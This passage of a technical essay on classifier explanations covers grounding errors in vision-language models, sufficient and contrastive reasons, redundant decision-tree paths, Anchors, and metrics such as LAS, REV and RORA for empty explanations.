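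The researchers then asked crowd workers whether the phrases matched the birds in 2,000 photographs, and counted a phrase as correct if at least two of three workers said it matched. The share of correct phrases rose only from 76.6% to 78.0%, compared with a rise from 79% to 85% in an earlier trial on 100 photographs. The share of sentences in which every phrase was correct rose more, from 52.1% to 62.0%. (The paper's text gives 51.5% and 59.7%.) The difference between the two measures suggests that the remaining errors fell in fewer sentences, or that the chosen sentences contained fewer phrases.

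Even after the repair, about four sentences in ten contained at least one phrase that the workers did not accept. Some errors were unrelated to typical features. For example, one bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the system described the beak as red.

Choosing sentences by the grounding model's average score, without the phrase-critic, did slightly worse than no check, with 49.9% of sentences fully correct. One sentence chosen this way described the same bird as having "a white eye and a red eye".

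The repair also lets the system draw a box around the region it matched to each phrase. Crowd workers found explanations with boxes more informative in 41.9% of comparisons and equally informative in 49.3%. A box gives a reviewer a specific place to look. Even if the phrase is true of the image, the box does not show that the region influenced the classifier, because the boxes come from a different model.

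The researchers also used the phrase-critic to explain why a bird does not belong to another species. They took features that the system had cited for a similar-looking bird of the other species and chose the one that matched the photograph worst. A crested auklet, for example, does not have a long flat bill, so it is not a red-faced cormorant. This explanation has the same form as the reason for allowing Listing 2, that the tin is empty.

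### Current vision-language models

General vision-language models, which accept images and text and reply in text, can now explain image labels without the special training the 2016 system needed. They still cite typical features that are not visible in the picture, although nobody has measured how often they do this when explaining labels.

The most direct evidence comes from *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on photographs of insects. An entomologist reviewed the explanations for about 20 images. In one case, a model correctly placed an insect in the order of moths and butterflies but cited a coiled tongue that is not visible in the photograph. It then named the correct family and cited the insect's hearing organs, which are not visible either.

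These claims may well be true of the insect, because moths of that family generally have both features. But the model could only have inferred them from the label, so they cannot support it. The reasoning is circular: the insect is a moth, so it has a coiled tongue, so it is a moth. Explanation D also uses outside knowledge, but a reviewer can find the capsules in the listing. For a photograph, then, image relevance must mean that the feature is visible, not just that the animal probably has it.

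The entomologist also found failures of class relevance. One explanation placed a moth in the wrong family because of its snout-like mouthparts and narrow forewings, which occur in many families. An explanation for a leaf-footed bug, however, used visible features that identified the family. The researchers had selected difficult images in which the model named a narrower group than the expert could, so these examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

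*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, measured the underlying tendency with counting questions. It used 554 image pairs, each with a normal image and an altered copy, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, had to count the part that differed. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When a model was wrong about an altered image, it gave the usual number 77% of the time.

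When an animal was missing a leg or another part, the models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases, compared with 22% to 36% when parts had been added. An animal with a missing part is like the woodpecker without a red spot. Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word such as "animal" made almost no difference, so the models were reacting to how the animal looked. Warning the models that some images had been altered raised their accuracy on those images to only 53.8%.

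*CounterCount* tests answers rather than explanations, and its images are artificial. Most models also answered without a reasoning stage, but turning on reasoning for four of them raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points. A model that has to list the features of a familiar animal would probably show the same tendency, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

The definition baseline also has a modern equivalent in some image classifiers. They use a language model to list the features of each class, match the image to those lists, and present the matching features as the reason for the label. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) points out that the language model receives only the class name. For "strawberry" it lists red fruit and green leaves, even if the images are pencil sketches. The paper proposes choosing the features that best match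 the collection of images. This would help with sketches, but the list would still describe a class rather than an individual picture.

*RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs from which nobody could identify the species, for example because the view was blocked or the bird's call was needed. Even when the models rightly declined to name the bird, they generally failed to give the correct reason.

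### Scoring the two conditions separately

Researchers can now score each condition without training a special network. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to turn an explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image and answer them. The share of "yes" answers is the score for visual fidelity, which corresponds to image relevance. To score contrastiveness, which corresponds to class relevance, they remove the possible answers from the explanation and estimate how strongly the remaining text supports each answer. Without this removal, a label restatement would get a high score by naming the label.

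In the paper's example, a model labels a photograph "noon" when the correct answer is "afternoon". Its explanation mentions a clock on a building, but not the time on the clock, and shadows that supposedly show the sun at its peak. Half of the details pass the check, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports "noon" with probability 0.98, but it also supports "afternoon" with probability 0.72, and the other options hardly at all. Contrastiveness is therefore about 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01), or 0.57.

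The two scores distinguish correct answers from wrong ones best when multiplied together. Across three models and three sets of questions, correct answers scored higher than wrong ones by 0.106 on visual fidelity, 0.119 on contrastiveness and 0.161 on the product. But for GPT-4o on photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, the product was slightly higher for wrong answers.

Class relevance may now be the harder condition to meet. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects from a few examples and explain their answers. A fifth model scored the explanations from 1 to 5. Ordinary prose explanations averaged 4.46 for making only claims that the image supports, but 3.69 for naming features that separate the class from the alternatives. The score for naming such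 features fell as the number of possible classes increased from two to four.

The two scales may not be equally strict, and the models were instructed to use only visible evidence. The scorer was also a language model, although its scores for distinguishing features agreed fairly well with those of three researchers on a sample of 192 trials.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also asked the models for a rule, the facts of the image and the step between them. When the models listed features, wrote "if–then" rules and checked which rule the image satisfied, the score for distinguishing features rose to 3.91. When they had to express the same structure in a formal logic, the score dropped to 3.10. Classification accuracy was 90.1% in that format, compared with 93.8% when the models gave only a label, and most of the drop in accuracy came from one small model. The claims in formal logic were still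 mostly true of the image, with a score of 4.40, but the models often filled in the required form without naming anything that set the class apart.

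## The smallest set of facts that settles a label

Some classifiers work on a short list of features, such as yes-or-no facts about a listing. For these, a program can determine exactly which facts of an instance settle its label. Suppose a marketplace's classifier uses three features:

- A: the listing names a prescription medicine.
- B: the listing asks for payment.
- C: the listing links to a banned pharmacy.

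The classifier flags a listing if (A and B) or C. Each of A, B and C is either 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", so there are eight possible inputs, and the classifier flags five of them.

### Sufficient reasons

Suppose a listing mentions a medicine (A=1), contains no request for money (B=0) and links to a banned pharmacy (C=1). The classifier flags every listing with such a link, so C=1 alone settles the label. This makes {C=1} a sufficient reason for the flag, meaning a smallest set of feature values that determines the label whatever values the other features take.

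Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, defined such sets under the name "PI-explanations". Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, adopted the name "sufficient reason", and other researchers use "abductive explanation". If f(x) is the label of an input x, and v is the instance, then a set S of features is a sufficient reason for f(v) when:

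1. for every possible input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v); and
2. no smaller set contained in S meets condition 1.

Condition 2 requires only that no fact in the set is unnecessary. A listing with A=B=C=1 has two sufficient reasons, {A, B} and {C}. {A, B} qualifies even though {C} is shorter, because neither A nor B alone guarantees a flag.

Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a college that admits applicants who passed its entrance exam and also have high grades, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. He has two sufficient reasons for admission: the exam with the earlier application, and the exam with the work experience. Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but she has no work experience and is applying for the first time. Under the same rule, her only sufficient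 reason is the exam with the grades.

Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with a single sufficient reason. By that standard, "We flagged this listing because it links to a banned pharmacy" is correct when A=1, B=0 and C=1, but incomplete when A, B and C are all 1.

An omitted reason can be important. A second college also admits anyone who passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, as Susan does. "You passed the exam and have high grades" is still a sufficient reason for admitting her, but it leaves out that her hometown could have replaced her grades. Her admission is not biased, since she would get in from any town, but her full list of reasons would show an auditor that the college treats some other applicants differently because of where they live.

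A full list of sufficient reasons can be too long to read. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes. Its decision about one Republican had 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. None of its decisions had a sufficient reason with fewer than nine votes. To get a shorter kind of explanation, the researchers also kept all the "no" votes fixed and looked for the fewest "yes" votes that preserved the label, which was three for the same Republican.

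Like the fraud check on the camera listing, the classifier for votes combines many weak signs. If the marketplace flagged every listing with at least three of the four signs of fraud, any three would be a sufficient reason. But a fourth sign makes fraud much more likely, so a sufficient reason can leave out evidence that should affect a reviewer's confidence in the label.

### Facts whose change alters the label

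A contrastive explanation of the label a classifier f gives an input v is a minimal set of features whose change can alter that label. A set Y qualifies if some input x agrees with v on every feature outside Y and has f(x) ≠ f(v), and no proper subset of Y has this property.

If the seller of the listing with A=B=C=1 removes only the link, the classifier still flags the listing because it names the medicine and gives a price. If the seller removes only the price, the classifier still flags it because of the link. To get the listing allowed, the seller has to remove the link and either the price or the name of the medicine. The contrastive explanations are therefore {A, C} and {B, C}.

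Each sufficient reason shares at least one feature with each contrastive explanation. If a pair shared none, changing the features in the contrastive explanation could change the label while leaving the sufficient reason intact, but a sufficient reason guarantees the label. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove the stronger result that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so a program can compute either list from the other. A feature therefore appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out.

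This relationship can be used to find a mistake in the paper that proved it. Ignatiev and colleagues use a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. The tree predicts "skip" for long items and "read" for short ones in a new thread. For short items in an old thread, it predicts "read" only if the reader knows the author. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, the paper gives {short, new thread} as the only sufficient reason. But the tree predicts "read" for every short item by a known author, so {short, known author} is also a sufficient reason. The contrastive explanations, {length} and {thread, author}, yield both reasons. The second was probably easy to miss because the tree's path for this item ends before it tests the author.

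### Why reciting the path is not enough

Suppose the marketplace's classifier is a decision tree that tests A first, then B if A holds, then C if the label is still undecided. A natural way to explain why it flagged a listing is to recite the conditions on the path the listing took.

| A, B, C | Conditions on the path | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | A=1, B=1 | {A, B} and {C} | {A, C} and {B, C} |
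| 1, 1, 0 | A=1, B=1 | {A, B} | {A} and {B} |
| 1, 0, 1 | A=1, B=0, C=1 | {C} | {C} |
| 0, 1, 1 | A=0, C=1 | {C} | {C} |
| 0, 0, 1 | A=0, C=1 | {C} | {C} |

For A=1, B=0, C=1, the path gives "It names a prescription medicine, asks for no payment and links to a banned pharmacy". All of this is true, but the link alone settles the label, so a seller who deletes only the medicine's name will get another flag. For A=B=C=1, the path stops after B and omits the link, so a seller who removes only the price will also get another flag.

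The path records the tests the tree ran. For A=B=C=1, the tree never tested C, although C would have settled the label. Sufficient reasons describe how the label depends on the features, not necessarily the steps the classifier took.

Testing the features in a different order cannot remove all the idle conditions. A tree without them would need one path for {A, B} and another for {C}. A listing with A=B=C=1 would fit both paths, but a tree sends each listing down only one.

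In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) measured how common idle conditions are. They call a path redundant if it contains at least one condition that isn't needed to determine the label. By that definition, three of the five paths in the marketplace's tree are redundant: the two that end in a flag after testing C, and the one for A=1, B=0, C=0, where the values of B and C are enough to determine that the listing is allowed.

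The researchers trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, ITI and Interpretable AI, the second of which aims to produce readable trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees. In an Interpretable AI tree for lending data, 73% of the 23 paths were redundant, and the redundant paths covered 80% of the possible inputs. About a quarter of the features on the redundant paths were unnecessary. A tree for handwritten digits had 61 paths, none of them redundant. Deep trees could have much more redundancy. One path in a tree for thyroid data had 40 steps, although five or six features were enough to fix the label.

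Making trees as small as possible does not solve the problem. Izza and colleagues examined four published trees from programs that search for optimal sparse trees, and between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these trees classifies positions in noughts and crosses. One of its paths tests five squares, but the crosses in the top-right and bottom-right corners are enough to determine the label.

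They also proved that some rules make idle conditions unavoidable. Suppose a policy has 20 clauses, and a listing violates the policy if it breaks any one of them. A tree has to test the clauses one after another, so a listing that breaks only the last clause gets a path with 20 conditions, 19 of which are for clauses it didn't break.

A program can quickly remove unnecessary conditions from a path by trying to drop each one in turn and checking whether the listing could then reach a different label. For A=1, B=0, C=1, it can drop A and then B, but dropping C would allow the label to change, so {C} remains. Processing a whole Interpretable AI tree this way took an average of 0.06 seconds.

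Shortening the path cannot supply the missing link for A=B=C=1, because the path never tested that feature. Izza and colleagues deliberately restrict their explanations to features on the path, arguing that other features offer little insight into why the path leads to its label. This is reasonable for someone studying the tree, but a seller wants to know about the listing and needs to hear about the link.

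A program can search all the features instead, but the order in which it tries to drop them determines which reason it finds. If it first tries to drop C from {A, B, C}, it ends with {A, B}, but if it starts with A, it ends with {C}. Someone who sees only one result cannot tell that the other exists.

### Anchors: reasons that usually hold

A guarantee about every possible input is often impossible to compute, particularly for a classifier whose internal workings are secret. Anchors, a method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, doesn't require one. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a set of facts that makes the same label highly likely when the other features vary according to some distribution, whereas a sufficient reason makes the label certain.

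Two quantities describe an anchor. Its precision is the share of inputs containing those facts that receive the same label as the instance. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that contain those facts. If the eight possible inputs are equally likely, the candidates for A=B=C=1 compare as follows:

| Facts held fixed | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 100% |
| {A} | 75% | 50% |
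| {B} | 75% | 50% |
| {C} | 100% | 50% |
| {A, B} | 100% | 25% |

The method starts with no facts and adds them one at a time, keeping the few most promising sets at each stage. It estimates precision by creating altered copies of the instance, running the classifier on them and counting how often the label stays the same. It uses more copies where it is hard to tell which of the leading sets is better. Among the sets that reach a chosen precision, such as 95%, it selects the one with the greatest coverage. In this example, that set would be {C}.

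Anchors needs only the classifier's answers, so it can work with models of any size. The result depends on how it makes the altered copies. Suppose 97 of every 100 listings that name a prescription medicine also ask for payment, and the copies follow this pattern. For a listing with A=B=1 and C=0, {A} alone then has a precision of at least 97% and passes the threshold. The explanation would be "It names a prescription medicine", with no mention of payment, although the classifier would allow a listing that only names one. Darwiche and Hirth note that researchers call such an approximation "optimistic", because it leaves out part of a sufficient reason.

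### Is a sufficient reason just a small rule?

If {C} is a sufficient reason, then the classifier flags every listing that links to a banned pharmacy. This is a general claim about the classifier, so one might object that the explanation only replaces a long rule with a shorter one.

The objection is partly right, because specificity is a matter of degree. Of the eight possible inputs, {C} covers four, {A, B} covers two, and the full list of an instance's features covers one. But a sufficient reason also has to be true of the instance. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) formally treats a set of values guaranteeing a label as a global property of the classifier, and the explanation as local because the instance has those values. The claim "This listing links to a banned pharmacy" could be false, and a reviewer can check it by following the link. In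 the covering-law account, a clause about banned pharmacies is the law and the link is the condition.

The most specific explanation is rarely the best. A full list of the features covers a single input and leaves the reader to work out which of them mattered. Even a short reason can be too specific when it involves numbers. The lender with a 40% limit would refuse an applicant whose repayments are 46% of income. Fixing that feature at 46% guarantees a refusal, but the applicant can't tell from this that 41% would also lead to one. Izza and colleagues therefore prefer to state the range of values that the path allows, in this case "more than 40%". The applicant needs both the range and their own figure to see how far the figure would have to change.

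Some generality in a reason also supports the commitment to treat like cases alike, which Schauer says comes with giving reasons. Darwiche and Hirth prove that if two decisions by the same classifier share a sufficient reason, they must have the same label. A marketplace that cites {C} will therefore keep that commitment as long as it uses the same classifier.

However, a sufficient reason does not justify the label. The listing for the empty amoxicillin tin names a prescription medicine and gives a price of £10, so {A, B} is a sufficient reason for flagging it, but the flag is wrong. The error is in feature A, which counts naming a medicine as offering one. The classifier, or whoever designed its features, decides what counts as an offer before the formal method starts, so the method cannot detect a mistake in that decision. A reviewer might detect it if the explanation includes the words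 that led to A=1.

### Why this label and not another

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that people's questions are contrastive. People ask "why event P happened instead of some event Q" (quoted in Ignatiev et al.). The person asking often leaves Q unstated, but it affects which facts belong in the answer.

With only two labels, a decision can be contrasted with only one alternative. Suppose the marketplace now has three labels. It removes a listing that links to a banned pharmacy, holds a listing for review if it names a prescription medicine and asks for payment but has no such link, and allows everything else. A listing with A=B=1 and C=0 is held, and all three values are needed to guarantee that label. A seller who asks why the listing wasn't allowed needs to hear about the medicine and the request for payment,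 since removing either would get it allowed. A reviewer who asks why it wasn't removed needs a different fact, that it has no banned link.

For a listing with A=B=C=1, which the marketplace removes, how much has to change depends on the alternative label. The link explains why the listing was removed rather than held. To explain why it was not allowed, the marketplace also has to mention the medicine and the price, because deleting the link would only move the listing to the review queue. The ordinary definition of a contrastive explanation accepts a change to any other label, so it would give only the link. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that the definition is simple to adapt to a particular alternative.

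A marketplace can use this to shorten its explanations. A seller usually wants the listing back, so "allowed" is a sensible default label to contrast with the decision. A reviewer may be choosing between two kinds of violation, so the marketplace would have to ask which ones or infer them from the task.

### Large models

Even for decision trees, some of these computations are hard. A program can find one sufficient reason quickly, but there may be exponentially many. Darwiche and Ji report in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) that finding even one of the shortest is hard for a broad class of classifiers that includes trees. Contrastive explanations are easier to compute. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can compute all of them for a tree of yes-or-no features in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than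 a fixed power of the problem's size.

For a neural network, checking even one candidate is difficult, because the program has to establish that no combination of values for the remaining features changes the label. Thirty yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations, and 100 have about 10³⁰. According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), the check is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Practical programs can often rule out many combinations at once, but this becomes harder as networks grow.

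*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the work by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network produces a set of outputs that is certain to contain the original network's output. If every output in the set leads to the same label, the original network must also give that label. If the set is wide enough to include outputs that lead to different labels, the program has to use a more detailed version of the network.

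*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits on how far the network's output can move and uses them to discard irrelevant features. The method does not depend on the order in which a program tries to drop the features. The researchers describe it as the first to scale to large neural networks while also reducing the size of explanations. They report shorter explanations and faster running times than an earlier method, VERIX+, on medium and large networks. Because the limits are approximate, an explanation can contain features that a minimal one would omit, so the researchers also estimate how far it could be from minimal.

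Both methods limit how much the remaining features may vary. If each remaining pixel of a photograph may become only slightly lighter or darker, the guarantee covers small changes in the background but not a different background. This is weaker than the guarantee in the original definition, which allows the other features to take any value.

The problem is much larger for a language model that judges listings. Suppose a listing has 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. An explanation that fixes 20 tokens leaves 80 open, which gives about 10³⁷⁶ possible texts. That is too many to check one by one, and the methods for smaller networks would have to rule out enormous groups of texts at once.

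Most of those texts would also be nonsense. A set of words might guarantee a flag in every listing that a person would write and fail only on a meaningless string. It would not be a sufficient reason under the strict definition, so the program would have to add more words to the explanation. Restricting the guarantee to realistic listings would avoid this, but someone would have to define "realistic". Anchors can sample such listings and estimate how often the label holds, but a sample cannot rule out an exception.

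## Measuring what an explanation adds

A sufficient reason is built from a fixed list of features, but most explanations people read are sentences. Researchers in natural language processing have tried to measure how much these sentences add to the input and label the reader already has. One motivation was the discovery that people, too, write explanations that add nothing.

### Empty explanations in a training set

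For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had 6,325 crowd workers explain the labels in a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and is labelled by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The explanation for this pair is that holding a stick involves using one's hands.

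The collection page rejected very short explanations and copies of either sentence. Workers also had to highlight the words that mattered and use at least half of them. Even so, many filled in a template:

- "[Premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment
- "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs
- "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]" for contradictions

A sentence like this is a vacuous rationale because it only combines the input with the label. Anyone given the sentence pair and its label can write one without understanding either sentence.

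The researchers compiled a list of 56 such templates, according to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets. They treated an explanation as empty if its edit distance from a template, meaning the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other, was less than 10. This caught 11% of the explanations, and the researchers collected replacements, but some empty ones remained. *NILE* (2020) describes a stricter filter, which drops every training example whose explanation contains the whole premise or the whole hypothesis. *LIREx* (2020) counts more than 17,000 such examples, about 3% of the training set.

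A filter of this kind finds only the crudest cases. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019) also includes "X implies Y" in its list of patterns that match most e-SNLI explanations. What an explanation adds depends on how the writer fills in the pattern. "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it" follows the pattern, but it picks out the part of the premise that supports the label and leaves out the man's orange vest.

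Another dataset, CoS-E, contains explanations for the answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note that about 20% of the explanations in version 1.1 come from a small set of duplicated texts unrelated to the question. These texts do not match a template, so finding them requires a check other than template matching.

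### Predicting the label from the explanation

A more general approach is to measure a classifier's simulatability, which is how well an observer, either a person or a second model, can predict its outputs. An explanation's contribution is the difference between the observer's accuracy with it and without it.

A label restatement can get a perfect score on this measure. Suppose reviewers who see only the listings correctly predict 80% of the marketplace classifier's labels. If the classifier adds "It breaks our rules" to every listing it flags and "It follows our rules" to every other, the reviewers' accuracy rises to 100%. Explanation B, the quoted clause, also raises it to 100% if the classifier attaches clauses only to listings it flags.

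Hase and colleagues call it leakage when the observer can get the label from the explanation alone. They do not consider leakage a fault in itself, because a good explanation usually reveals the label it supports. They estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the label. Camburu and colleagues had similarly found that a network that read only the e-SNLI explanations predicted 96.83% of the labels correctly. Explanation D, which names the capsules, also leaks the label.

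Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is an attempt to separate an explanation's content from the label it reveals. Hase and colleagues use a trained language model as the observer and compute the score as follows:

1. Give the observer the explanation alone. If it predicts the label correctly, the explanation belongs to the leaking group, and otherwise to the non-leaking group.
2. In each group, take the observer's accuracy with the input and the explanation, and subtract its accuracy with the input alone.
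3. Average the two differences, giving the groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak, and accuracy in that group rises from 94% to 99%. In the other 100, it rises from 70% to 85%. The average gain over all 1,000 is 6 points, but LAS is 10 points, the average of 5 and 15, because it weights the two groups equally.

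In the experiments, human explanations scored 14.7 points on the commonsense questions and 4.3 on e-SNLI. The adjustment made a large difference for some models. With one model's e-SNLI explanations, the observer predicted 93.7% of the labels, but LAS was −15.8 because the explanations that did not leak the label tended to mislead the observer. When crowd workers rated explanations from 1 to 5, label leakage was the best predictor of a high rating. The effect was small (3.21 against 3.02 on e-SNLI), but it suggests that human ratings will not filter out explanations that restate the label.

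The adjustment stops a large leaking group from dominating the average, but within that group an explanation that restates the label still gets credit for every label the observer could not have predicted from the input. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined.

### REV: information beyond a vacuous rationale

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, change the baseline. They compare the explanation with a vacuous rationale, so that an explanation gets credit only for what it adds to the input and label combined. The computation has four steps:

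1. A program combines the input x and the label y into a vacuous rationale b. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", b is a sentence stating that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator.
2. An evaluator g′, a fine-tuned language model, learns to predict the label from b.
3. Another evaluator, g, learns to predict the label from b and a human-written explanation together.
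4. For a new explanation r, the score compares the probabilities that the two evaluators give to the label:

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

Although b contains the answer, g′ receives only that sentence and has to identify which of its words are the answer, so its predictions can still be uncertain.

Suppose g′ gives the label a probability of 0.90, and g, which also has the explanation, gives it 0.99. With natural logarithms, the score is log 0.99 − log 0.90, or about 0.095. If the explanation leaves the probability at 0.90, the score is 0. If the explanation points to a different answer and the probability falls to 0.45, the score is −0.69. The maximum possible score is lower when b alone already makes the label probable. Starting from 0.90, a rise to complete certainty would score only 0.105, whereas a rise from 0.50 to 0.99 gives a score of 0.68.

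Chen and colleagues tested the measure on ECQA, a dataset with more careful explanations for the same kind of commonsense question. They compared REV with LAS and with RQ, a version of simulatability that uses the correct labels and makes no adjustment for leakage. Human explanations scored highest on all three, but vacuous rationales also scored high on LAS and RQ, and low only on REV. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with smaller evaluators. Vacuous rationales scored 0.013 on REV, against 0.284 for human explanations. On LAS, they scored 0.425, higher than the 0.365 for human explanations.

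Chen and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to the problem of the quoted rule. For each of 250 correct answers from ECQA, they found a sentence in a database of general statements that mentioned the answer but had no particular connection with the question. These sentences averaged 0.26 on REV, still above zero, while the human explanations for the same items averaged 1.14. Some scored far lower, such as "Bark is covering", which scored −4.37 for a question about how dogs communicate, with the answer "bark". But "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 as an explanation of where to put a car, almost as much as the human explanation at 0.48.

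The driveway sentence is also false, but REV does not measure whether an explanation is true or whether the label it supports is right. Chen and colleagues scored explanations from two older language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, which had answered 77% and 59% of the questions correctly. GPT-3's explanations averaged 0.92 and LaMDA's averaged 0.99, so the less accurate model scored slightly higher. On the marketplace, "It offers amoxicillin, a prescription-only medicine" could score well as an explanation for the empty tin's listing, because it supports the wrong label with relevant new information.

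### RORA: ignoring the words that give the label away

Jiang and colleagues object that b can itself reveal the label. If g′ can predict the label almost with certainty from b alone, even a good explanation can add little. This may be partly why human explanations in e-SNLI average only 0.075 on REV, since b for those pairs is a sentence such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach", which all but names the label "entailment". Chen and colleagues instead attribute the low average to the templates that the writers used.

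Another objection is that a person who judges an explanation has read the question, whereas REV's evaluators are given only b and the explanation. Jiang and colleagues found that an explanation that only restated the question scored 0.436 on REV, higher than the human explanations in their comparison. This is probably because an evaluator given both the question and b can identify the answer as the part that differs.

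Their own measure, RORA, starts from the question and tries to make the evaluator ignore leaked labels:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. The words it relies on most are probably leaks, because a small model tends to learn shortcuts rather than reasoning.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible label. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False", while the rest of the explanation stays much the same.
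3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty if it is not equally well suited to each. Since the rewritten words now point to different labels while the correct label stays the same, the evaluator learns to disregard them.
4. The score is the log probability that this evaluator gives the correct label from the question and the explanation, minus the log probability from a baseline model that has only the question.

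The researchers tried this on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. One of them concerns whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation gives the relevant facts, such as that horses are bigger than people. The scores are comparable down a column but not across a row:

| Explanation | RORA | REV | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.138 |
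| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.406 |
| Vacuous rationale | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.376 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | 0.406 |

RORA is the only one of the three measures that scores both sets of facts above both empty explanations. Adding the answer to the facts hardly changes its score, which is correct because leaking the label is harmless if the explanation also has content. On explanations written by four language models, RORA's scores for individual items correlated at 0.36 with human judgements, compared with 0.05 for REV. This is a clear improvement, but most of the variation in the human judgements remains unexplained.

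### Why a quoted rule can still score well

All of these measures target label restatement. Rule restatement is a different fault because it adds new information. Suppose b is "The listing 'Amoxicillin 500 mg, 20 capsules, unopened, £10' is prohibited". The clause "Listings may not offer prescription medicines for sale" is not in b, and an evaluator that reads it may well assign the label a higher probability, in which case REV would give the clause a positive score.

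RORA's treatment of the clause would depend on which listings come with one. If only flagged listings do, the clause's words reveal the label, and RORA should learn to ignore them. If allowed listings also come with the clause that the classifier checked, the words alone don't reveal the label. The evaluator can then apply the clause to the listing, and RORA credits the clause with the result.

The REV paper offers some evidence of this. One of its four datasets, QuaRTz, asks about particular situations and pairs each question with a statement of general knowledge about how one quantity affects another. Chen and colleagues used these statements as the explanations. The statements are rules in form, and the reader has to apply them to the situation in the question. They averaged 1.39, the highest score of any dataset, compared with 0.79 for the human explanations in ECQA. The averages are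 not strictly comparable, because the datasets differ in how much b leaves open. But a general statement can clearly score well on REV without mentioning the instance.

What B lacks is any dependence on the listing. Mutual information, a standard quantity from information theory, can express this. The following is an illustration and not an established test of explanations. Let X be the listing, E the explanation and Y the label, and let the label name the clause, so that choosing the clause conveys nothing extra. Then

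I(E; X | Y) = H(X | Y) − H(X | E, Y)

where H is uncertainty in bits. The formula gives the amount by which reading the explanation reduces uncertainty about which listing it belongs to, for someone who already knows the label.

Suppose the classifier has flagged only the capsules (Listing 1) and the empty tin (Listing 2), and each is equally likely to be under review. Before reading the explanation, a person has one bit of uncertainty about which one is under review.

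| Explanation of Listing 1 | Explanation of Listing 2 | Information |
|---|---|---|
| The quoted clause | The quoted clause | 0 bits |
| "It offers 20 capsules of amoxicillin" | "It offers an empty amoxicillin tin" | 1 bit |
| "This is listing 4471" | "This is listing 4472" | 1 bit |
| "It offers an empty amoxicillin tin" | "It offers 20 capsules of amoxicillin" | 1 bit |

The clause leaves the uncertainty at one bit, so it provides no information about the instance. Neither does the definition model for birds, which wrote the same sentence for every photograph of a species. A score of zero is therefore good evidence that an explanation only restates the label or the rule.

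A positive score is much weaker evidence. The serial numbers get the maximum score because each one is paired with exactly one listing. The last row gets it for the same reason, although both of its explanations are false. Even a paraphrased clause could get a positive score if a language model's wording depended on the listing.

Requiring a good score on both relevance and mutual information would rule out the serial number alone and the clause alone. It would not rule out a text that combines them, such as "This is listing 4471. Listings may not offer prescription medicines for sale." This text states a fact about the listing and a relevant rule, but the fact does not meet any condition of the rule, and neither measure detects that the rule has not been applied to the listing.

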